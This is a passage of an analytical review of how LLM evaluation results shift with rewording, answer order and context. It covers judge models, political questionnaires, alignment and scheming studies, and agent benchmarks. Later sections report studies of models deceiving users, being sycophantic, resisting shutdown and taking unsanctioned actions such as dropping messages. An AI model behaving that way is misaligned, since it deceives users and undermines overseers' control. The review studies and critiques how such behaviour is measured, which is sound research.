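This measure hides changes that offset each other, much as letter counts do in multiple-choice tests. If f₁ is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and f₂ the share on which it picks the second in both, then without ties

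position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2 and flip rate = f₁ + f₂

The flip rate is therefore at least twice the position bias, and it can be much higher. A bias of 0.192 means that at least 38% of verdicts changed with the order.

The published figures do not always fit this relation. Llama 3.3 70B has a bias of 0.057 but a flip rate of only 7.7%, so ties or a difference in the tested items probably affected one of the two numbers. Ties alone can produce a small apparent bias. A judge with no position preference that called 10% of pairs a tie would pick the first answer 45% of the time, which could register as a bias of 0.05. Differences among the low scores may therefore mean little, but ties alone would produce Qwen's score only if they made up 38% of pairs.

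Repeating the same prompt does not detect position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time the order is unchanged. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test-retest reliability in the audit, at 0.992, and the largest position bias.

Flip rates were generally higher on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were more consistent there than on MT-Bench. As with multiple-choice options, order seems to matter most when the model can't tell which answer is right.

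### The same judge on another task

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap test on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. The judge could choose either summary or declare a tie. The table gives the number of pairs on which the judge's verdict changed.

| Judge | Verdict changed | Second summary both times | First summary both times | Other changes |
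|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 79% of the pairs, so its verdicts contained very little information about quality. This would be a position bias of about 0.40 on the scale that Norman and colleagues used. They measured 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench.

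The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Two summaries of one article may be harder to tell apart than two chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues also required the judge to reply with a single letter, while the data from the other audit include the judges' written reasoning. A position-bias score seems to apply to a particular model, task and prompt, so a tester should measure it again when the task or prompt changes.

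DeepSeek's result is less clear, because some of its 142 changes may be noise. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated identical pairwise prompts at temperature zero, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict about 8% of the time. Their items were different, but a similar rate here would account for more than half of the 142 changes.

A tester could also shuffle the criteria in a rubric, or list the scores from 5 down to 1, and check whether the same answer still gets the same score. Norman and colleagues used one comparison template throughout, so the results from MT-Bench and JudgeBench can't show how much this order matters. They note that rubric design is known to affect judges' biases.

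### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* tests whether a judge's verdict changes when its instructions are reworded. It has 880 items, each with two instructions meant to request the same decision. For example, one item pairs "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?" and keeps the statement the same.

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave the judge each instruction twice to separate the effect of wording from noise. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, repeated its score for a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time under the same wording and 79.2% of the time across wordings, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

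The table shows the average loss for the 25 judges, leaving out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, grouped into high and low | 2 | 7.4 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two answers | A or B | 4.5 |
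| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Grouping the coherence scores removed about three-fifths of the loss, so much of the instability comes from having five scores to choose from. Many of the changes were between adjacent scores. Anyone who needs exact scores still faces the full loss.

Models from the same developer are likely to share weaknesses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points. After seeing the first judge's results, they had chosen 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice.

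Leaving out the noisy judges is necessary because noise hides the effect of wording. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability p under one instruction and q under the other. If its answers are independent, the expected loss of agreement is

(p − q)²

If a change of instruction moves a judge from always answering "yes" to always answering "no", it loses all its agreement. If the change moves it from 60% "yes" to 40%, it loses only 4 points, because its verdicts already differ between repeated runs about half the time under either instruction. A small loss therefore indicates robustness only if the judge also gives consistent verdicts when the same instruction is repeated.

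The main weakness of *JudgeSense* is that nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgement, so some of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning, particularly for a quality as vague as coherence. The benchmark also includes no judges from OpenAI.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried five wordings of each judge prompt on five models and 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, they report an average of 0.24, but their listed results by task and model average 0.40. Either figure is a large drop, although kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 1 to 10, which exaggerates the instability of scores on long scales.

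They also had ten people rate answers using the reworded instructions, and report a kappa of 0.80. This suggests the wordings were close enough for people to apply consistently. However, they normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. Kappa can be negative, so if they rescaled its full range, a raw value of 0.60 would have become 0.80. People would still have been steadier than the average judge, but by less than they claim.

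Wording hardly affected the overall correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings. On three datasets, the correlation was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the original, even though many individual verdicts changed.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a much smaller study, found that changing the template can change a judge's usual preference as well as individual verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two templates. The answer that won most often changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

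Chance could explain some of those five cases. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time under both templates, two sets of 20 runs will produce opposite majorities about 19% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for 5 out of 20 is about 9% to 49%, and the cases are not fully independent, since both judges saw the same questions.

### Matching a reference and choosing a winner

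These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Hua and colleagues that a judge makes benchmark scores steadier. Their judge had a reference answer, so it did not need to know the correct answer itself or weigh one merit against another, and it had only two verdicts to choose from. They also varied only the tested models' prompts, so their experiment did not measure how sensitive the judge was to its own instructions.

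Choosing between two good answers is harder. In Yagubyan's main experiment, both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. The average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually picked a winner when they compared the answers directly. Over 50 runs per question, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging exaggerates differences, although a scale on which most answers get a 9 may also be too coarse to show real differences.

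Norman and colleagues' figures also suggest that judges struggle when answers are close. The best judges matched about 85% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, but their kappa was only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner in those pairs.

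The *Prompt Lottery* results broadly support the distinction. Average kappa was 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, 0.47 when they compared it with a reference, and 0.28 when they rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10. A reference also helped some judges more than others, with kappa ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

Subasic and colleagues used five wordings of a judge prompt to rank four models on 100 items per task. The ranking was least stable on SQuAD, where Kendall's tau between wordings averaged 0.18, even though the judge had a reference answer and SQuAD was one of the two datasets on which individual correctness scores agreed well. On one set of open-ended conversations, the ranking never changed. The SQuAD ranking was probably unstable because strong models answer nearly all the questions correctly. Their scores are then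 almost equal, and a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder them, even though a reference answer makes individual verdicts steadier.

### Correcting for order

Instead of averaging the two orders, a tester can estimate the judge's position bias and remove it. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, each pair has a number θ for how much the judge prefers answer A on its merits, and each judge has a number β for its preference for the first position. When A comes first, β adds to A's advantage, and when B comes first, β reduces it. The logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A over B is then

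- 2θ + 2β when A comes first
- 2θ − 2β when B comes first

Adding the two gives 4θ, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4β. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when B does. The odds of A are then 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. The method takes their geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2, so without position bias the judge would pick A with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. Coming first doubles an answer's odds with this judge. With only one order, a tester could not tell whether A won because of its merits or its position.

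A judge normally returns a verdict rather than a probability, so the method estimates β from many pairs. The full version also estimates the tendencies of human raters. On SummEval, the estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Coming second rather than first multiplied a summary's odds of being preferred by about 1.2, 3 and 110 respectively. DeepSeek's estimate was compatible with no bias.

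The correction assumes that position has the same effect on the log-odds of every pair. This fails if, for example, the judge favours the second answer only when the answers are long. The method also assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent given θ and β, and that the judge does not change over time. A preference for longer answers would appear in both orders, so the correction would leave it in the estimate of merit.

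The estimate can be wrong even when these assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a β of 2.0, and their method estimated 1.40. This means it estimated that the first position multiplied an answer's odds by 16, when the true factor was 55. Correcting with that estimate would leave a considerable part of a strong bias in place, although they describe the recovery as accurate.

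The correction also cannot recover a preference that is missing from the judge's verdicts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sees two summaries in both orders and picks the second one shown each time, its verdicts give almost no indication of which summary is better, and the corrected result stays close to even. With a bias that strong, a tester would do better to change the prompt or use another judge.

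## Rewording tests of opinions, values and alignment evaluations

Testers can check a model's mathematics answers against an answer key and a judge model's verdicts against human ones, but they have no such reference for a model's opinion on taxes or its willingness to deceive. When researchers report that a model "holds" left-wing views or "tends" to deceive, they are predicting how it will behave in conversations they have not tested. That prediction is reliable only if the behaviour stays the same under harmless changes to the test. If a model condemns a practice when asked for its "view" but accepts it when asked for its "thoughts", neither answer is a good guide to what it will tell the next user.

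The same problem affects alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying honest under pressure. A model that deceives in one carefully written scenario may tend to deceive in general, or the result may depend on a few words in that scenario.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but have no neutral option. The website places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given this test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the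 four options.

When Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that pressure, the models often declined to choose. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. A side that a model takes only when pressed is weak evidence that it has a view.

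Röttger and colleagues kept the pressure to choose an answer and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", for the two models that complied most. Mistral's two most distant results were (−3.6, −5.2) and (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left on the first axis and libertarian on the second. Each pair is about 3 points apart on axes that run from −10 to 10. Röttger and colleagues note that this exceeds the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, though the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because the website put the two candidates less than 3 points apart.

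Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but their individual answers were less stable. At least one of Mistral's ten answers contradicted the others on 14 of the 62 propositions. The same was true of GPT-3.5 on 23, including whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The results therefore support a claim about the models' general direction on this test, but not about how far left they are or their position on a particular proposition.

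Even the direction of a model's apparent political leaning may partly come from the test format. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quadrant of the political compass but looked much more centrist when the propositions were negated. A model that tends to agree with whatever statement it reads would behave this way. The models' answers also changed when Röttger and colleagues let them reply freely, which is closer to how people use them.

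*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire by citing earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on many different tests. This evidence is a good reply to the charge that the leaning is an accident of one questionnaire, but a weaker reply to the objection about format if the other tests also make the model choose from a list.

### Two hundred opinion questions

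Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". On average, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to a question on about 90% of its paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did so less often.

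They describe this as high consistency, but with five paraphrases and two possible answers, the most common answer always has a share of at least 60%, and a model choosing at random would average 69%. If "Neither" was rare, an average of 90% means that between a quarter and a half of the questions received at least one answer that differed from the most common one.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separates the models more clearly. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadier models and 0.31 for the other two. A low kappa can also come from one-sided answers. A model that answered "Yes" to a random 90% of prompts would agree with itself 82% of the time, but its kappa would be about zero.

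Another result suggests that some paraphrases changed the question. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B gave the same answer to 92.9% of the prompts, although each matched its own most common answer less than about 90% of the time. If the two models departed from their most common answers independently, they would agree on at most about 82% of prompts (0.9² + 0.1²), or 88% if the departures fell on the same few questions. Their actual agreement was higher, so the same wordings probably changed both models' answers in the same way.

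In the published example, the original question asks whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students", while one paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person who supports student grants but not free tuition could answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradiction. A single author checked the paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them.

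A high score also does not show that a model has opinions, since a model that answered "Neither" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Claude had the highest kappa but agreed with the other models on only 33 to 48% of prompts.

*Say It Another Way* (2025) made small, controlled wording changes to questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and found that even subtle changes could alter models' behaviour. A single BBQ score may therefore not be enough to certify a model as fair.

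### Wording compared with context

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) offers the best recent evidence that models' preferences can survive rewording, although its main finding is that they change with the deployment context. Models chose between countries on various traits in several deployment contexts. The researchers then repeated the experiment with an alternative wording and compared the effect of wording with that of context.

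| Measure | Change of context | Change of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of individual decisions that found a significant shift | 37% | 10% |
| Country-trait pairs with a significant shift in rank | 75.6% | 34.4% |

Changing the context also shifted ranks about three times as much, on average, as changing the wording. The effect of context appeared under both wordings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* calls the effect of paraphrasing incidental noise relative to context. That seems too generous, because rewording significantly changed the ranks of about a third of the pairs, and the comparison uses only one alternative wording. Still, a model whose choices depend more on context than on the question's wording has something like a preference, though one that varies with circumstances.

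### Rewording alignment evaluations

In mid-2026, a small team on an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording changes the results of alignment evaluations. They ran 14 models of widely varying ability on three evaluations, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy. They wrote the sycophancy evaluation themselves. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing, some at several strengths.

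The results did not support the team's expectations that more capable models would be steadier and that changes in tone or framing would matter more than surface changes. The same variation could raise one model's score and lower another's, and effects that were consistent within one evaluation did not carry over to the others.

In the sycophancy test, however, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did. The pattern was weaker in the other two evaluations. Hypothetical framing had the clearest effect, raising sycophancy scores mostly in the less capable models. The older Llama models account for much of that trend, and the team acknowledged that they had picked this result out of many. The 26 variations and three evaluations gave 78 combinations, of which about four would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

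The experiment was too small to reveal most trends. It used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, with 20 runs of each original and 4 of each variation. A model's honesty score for one variation is therefore based on about eight answers. For a model that is honest half the time, the difference between that score and the baseline has a 95% interval of about ±38 percentage points. The sycophancy judge gave scores between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, which may be why changes in sycophancy were easier to detect.

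More runs would reduce this noise, but they would not show what happens in other scenarios. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, where they could move in only one direction. The comparison with repeated runs is fair only if both sides average the same number of answers, because an average of 4 runs varies more than an average of 20. The team also had not measured how often GPT-4o-mini's variations changed the meaning of a question, and making a question hypothetical arguably does.

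The project shows that rewording can affect an alignment score, but gives little idea of how often this happens or in which models. A larger version would be affordable. The final run cost about $80 for seven base prompts, so 100 prompts per evaluation would cost roughly $3,400 at the same rate.

### A tendency that survived paraphrasing

ProtectionBench, the benchmark in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, has far more scenarios. Each of its 285 prompts describes a person or animal at little risk and an object in danger of immediate damage, and asks which the model would deal with first. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. Four human raters always chose the object, but all nine models sometimes chose the person or animal. The researchers call this Protection Mode.

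After filtering the paraphrases, the researchers ran 262 of them on four models, four times each. The table shows how often each model put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
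| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero. The researchers also counted the share of prompts on which the model chose the person or animal at least once in four runs, and found no reliable change there either. They say this supports robustness only to the rewrites they tested. Those rewrites were mild, since they had to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two choices.

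The intervals are also consistent with sizeable effects. DeepSeek's rate could have fallen by more than two-fifths, from 14.7% to 8.4%, and Jev's interval is too wide to be reassuring. As in accuracy tests, a stable average can hide changes on individual prompts. With the original wording, DeepSeek gave both answers over four runs on about 35% of the prompts. For such a model, Protection Mode is the rate at which it chooses one way, and a single answer is weak evidence of that rate.

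Changing the situation had a much larger effect than paraphrasing. When the researchers replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, such as a rubber ball beside a falling porcelain cup, every model chose the more vulnerable object at least 85% of the time. When they put the person or animal in real danger, every model chose the living subject at least 85% of the time. Jev, which had put the low-risk subject first in 79% of its decisions, never chose against the physical risk in either control. Each control has only ten prompts, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter much.

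The result also depended on the model's thinking setting. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the low-risk subject at least once on 34.7% of prompts with no extended thinking and on 7.7% with the most thinking. Reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol "has" Protection Mode would be misleading without stating the thinking setting.

The results of ProtectionBench and the five-day project are compatible. ProtectionBench averages over hundreds of prompts, so increases on some can offset decreases on others. The project measured the size of each change, regardless of direction, on a handful of prompts, and its variations altered tone and framing as well as words.

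### Scheming and missing controls

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. Much of the evidence for it comes from invented scenarios in which a model acts as a company's assistant and discovers a reason to misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. The work lost its funding after the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

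Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many scheming studies lack a proper control condition. Any model will sometimes behave imperfectly because of randomness and oddities in the prompt, so showing occasional misbehaviour is not enough. They suggest testing the same conflict under a harmless cover story. For example, a model given conflicting instructions about finishing a task and shutting down may waver between them, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. If it wavers just as much when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, then contradictory instructions rather than self-preservation explain the shutdown result.

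Summerfield and colleagues also object to inferring a model's character from the part it plays, because an actor who convincingly plays a gangster has not shown how he behaves off stage. A common reply is that a single example is enough when the danger is severe. They respond by comparing the evidence to line calls in tennis. A player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once could have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern suggests cheating. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

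*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same institute, uses this kind of control in 11 scenarios where a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as leaving out a message it had been asked to pass on. The study varied 12 features of the set-up independently and collected more than 600,000 answers from 23 models.

Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they affect what a model with its own goals would gain from misbehaving. Examples are a conflict between its goal and the users' goals, or a threat to replace it. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date, irrelevant filler text, or an instruction to act independently. Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

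P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

Here b sets the base rate for a given model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding log 2 to the sum doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to 50%. These two increases are the same size in the formula, although the second is much larger in percentage points.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well, and this did not change as models became more capable. Two of the largest effects among the non-strategic features came from instructions about acting independently and about avoiding actions that people would disapprove of, and a model ought to respond to both. The date and the filler text, which are closer to harmless changes, were not among the largest effects. The result therefore does not mean that half of the behaviour is a reaction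 to trivial wording.

Järviniemi and colleagues also explain how a search for misbehaviour can create a false result. Their first scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they revised them. For example, a tester might run 20 versions of a threatening scenario ten times each. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 10% for every version, the worst one will still show a rate of about 30% on average, by chance. If the tester keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 10%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. To limit this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

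Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, report results that depend even more on the set-up. They tested five older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 400 scenarios in which the model used software tools. They classified 22 to 32% of runs as scheming when there was no added goal or pressure. When the prompt gave the model a long-term goal, the rate rose to 74 to 81% in the four models for which they list it. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points.

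A stated goal changes the model's task, so the rise is not instability under rewording. Summerfield and colleagues' objection also applies, because a model that pursues a goal in its prompt may simply be following instructions. The absolute rates are doubtful for two further reasons. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, which favours high rates. They also report that, against human labels, their judge model had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. These figures are consistent only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, so the check does not show that it can recognise a run without scheming.

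### No settled disposition, or a conditional one

Suppose a model deceives the user in 5% of runs under one wording of a scenario and in 60% under another, and testers have ruled out noise, scoring errors and changes of meaning. One explanation is that the model has no settled disposition to deceive and its answer depends on accidental features of the text, so a new wording could produce almost any rate. This seems to fit the contradictory answers on the Political Compass Test, where replacing "thoughts" with "view" reversed a moral judgement.

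The other explanation is that the model has a disposition that depends on something the testers have not identified. Similarly, someone who is blunt with friends may be tactful with customers. Perhaps the model deceives users when the truth would disappoint them, and the second wording made the truth sound more disappointing. The ProtectionBench results fit this explanation better, since the models' choices changed little with the wording but a great deal with the physical risk.

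The second explanation is hard to refute, because a researcher can nearly always find some difference between two prompts after seeing the results. It becomes testable when it predicts the results of new prompts. A tester could write 40 scenarios, each in one version where the truth would please the user and one where it would disappoint them. Ten paraphrases of each version, with ten runs each, would take 8,000 answers. The two explanations predict different true rates of deception across the paraphrases:

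| | Truth pleases the user | Truth disappoints the user |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition that depends on disappointment | 3 to 7% | 55 to 65% |
| No settled disposition | 5 to 60% | 5 to 60% |

A tester who tried only one wording of each version could get 5% and 60% in either case, so the test needs the paraphrases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a similar design for moral and economic choices. It uses ten paraphrases of a general question to estimate how often a model follows a principle, then compares this rate with the model's choices when the question includes a specific context.

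The tester should estimate the effect of disappointment from 20 of the scenarios and use it to predict the rates in the other 20. If the prediction works, and most of the variation between paraphrases disappears once the tester subtracts run-to-run noise, the model has a conditional disposition. A version with the same structure but nothing at stake, like the dessert example, would show whether the disposition concerns deception in particular. Tracing the internal calculations that produce the model's answer could provide separate evidence.

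A failed prediction would rule out only the feature that the tester chose. The case that the model has no settled disposition becomes strong when several plausible features have failed to predict its behaviour and wording still explains most of the variation. If deception depends on disappointing news, the developer can test and train the model on prompts that involve disappointing news. If it depends on no general feature, testers can only report how often it occurs in a large sample of the prompts people actually write. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend making claims about specific uses of a model rather than about its values in general.

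## Evidence from agents, real users and deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far start with a complete question, which a researcher or program then edits. People who use a model for real work leave facts out, add them later, mix several kinds of error, and often give it tasks with many steps. Companies also put their own instructions before the user's text and occasionally revise them.

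Direct evidence about agents, real users and deployed systems is much more limited than the benchmark evidence. It consists mainly of a study of agents on two benchmarks, an experiment with simulated conversations, a randomised trial with members of the public, and one developer's report on faults in its own product. Only the last two involve real users, and neither isolates the effect of wording.

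### How consistently agents finish a task

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks an assistant to find and combine information from websites and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer. It left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

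They measure outcome consistency by running each task several times with an unchanged prompt. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. With five runs, one odd result lowers the score to 0.36 and two lower it to 0.04. The chance that two runs end differently is half of 1 minus the score. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so its consistency figures are too low.

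Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. The four agents with accuracy above 74% were also the most consistent, scoring at least 0.81. But they handled rewording hardly any better than the other eleven, with an average prompt robustness of 0.87 compared with 0.86.

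The table gives the τ-bench results for three agents, from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The number of tasks with mixed results is calculated from the other figures. Those figures are consistent with three runs per task, although the paper describes five.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Prompt robustness |
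|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 of 26 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku is almost as consistent as the newer agents because it fails most tasks every time. Three runs are also too few to reveal a lot of the instability, since an agent that solves a task 90% of the time gets the same result in all three runs 73% of the time.

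The prompt robustness scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 corresponds to 41 successes in 78 reworded runs, compared with 47 in 78 original runs, and ordinary variation between runs could plausibly explain that difference. The score also ignores overall gains from rewording, so random variation lowers its average below 1. For an agent as weak as Claude 3 Haiku, it would average about 0.9 over repeated experiments even if rewording had no effect. Like average accuracy, it also hides gains and losses that cancel out.

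Agents did worse on GAIA, the more open-ended benchmark, than on τ-bench. According to Princeton's page on GPT-5.5, the model's combined consistency score, which also covers the actions it took and the resources it used, was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rewording also caused larger losses on GAIA for several models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may follow a different line of search.

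Some of the rewordings were not equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps. Edits like this would make agents look more robust than they are.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but handle rewording poorly. The design of the fault test may explain this. Their software injected a fault, such as a timeout, into 20% of the agent's calls to other programs, but retried the call up to three times before reporting an error. In the published code, those retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent therefore saw an error in only about 2% of calls.

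The paper's main conclusion is that two years of progress raised accuracy much more than reliability. This is partly because overall reliability is an average that includes the scores for faults and for changes in data format, which were near 1 for most agents and had little room to rise. The narrower finding, that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, is more informative.

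### How small changes add up

An agent may take dozens of steps, so even a small chance of a change at each one can matter. If each of n steps has an independent chance q of a changed outcome, the chance that the whole run is unchanged is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 2% chance of flipping, 55% of 30-step runs will be unchanged (0.98³⁰). At 0.5% per step, 86% will be. To leave 95% unchanged, the chance per step would have to be below about 0.17%. A flip rate that seems negligible for single questions can therefore be too high for a long task.

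The calculation assumes that the risk is spread evenly across tasks. If the risk were instead 20% per step on one task in ten and zero on the rest, the average would still be 2% per step, but about 90% of runs would be unchanged. Benchmarks suggest that instability clusters on certain items, so the formula probably overestimates how many tasks are affected and underestimates the effect on fragile ones.

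An agent can also take different steps and reach the same result. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's lists of actions differed between runs by about 18% on average, counting actions added, deleted or replaced, but 21 of the 26 tasks had the same outcome in every run. Many tasks can be completed in more than one way, and an agent can look up a fact again or correct an error. But some early changes, such as opening the wrong customer's booking, can make all the later steps wrong. The τ-bench figures can't show how often agents recover from mistakes, because a different action is not necessarily a mistake.

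### The same task over several messages

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes and wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

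They gave 15 models each task in three ways: as the original instruction, as reworded pieces of that instruction joined in a single message, and as a conversation with at most one new piece per message. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The joined version contains the same reworded pieces as the conversation, so its scores show how much of the loss comes from rewording. The table gives average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested.

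| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Issue commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a mathematics problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

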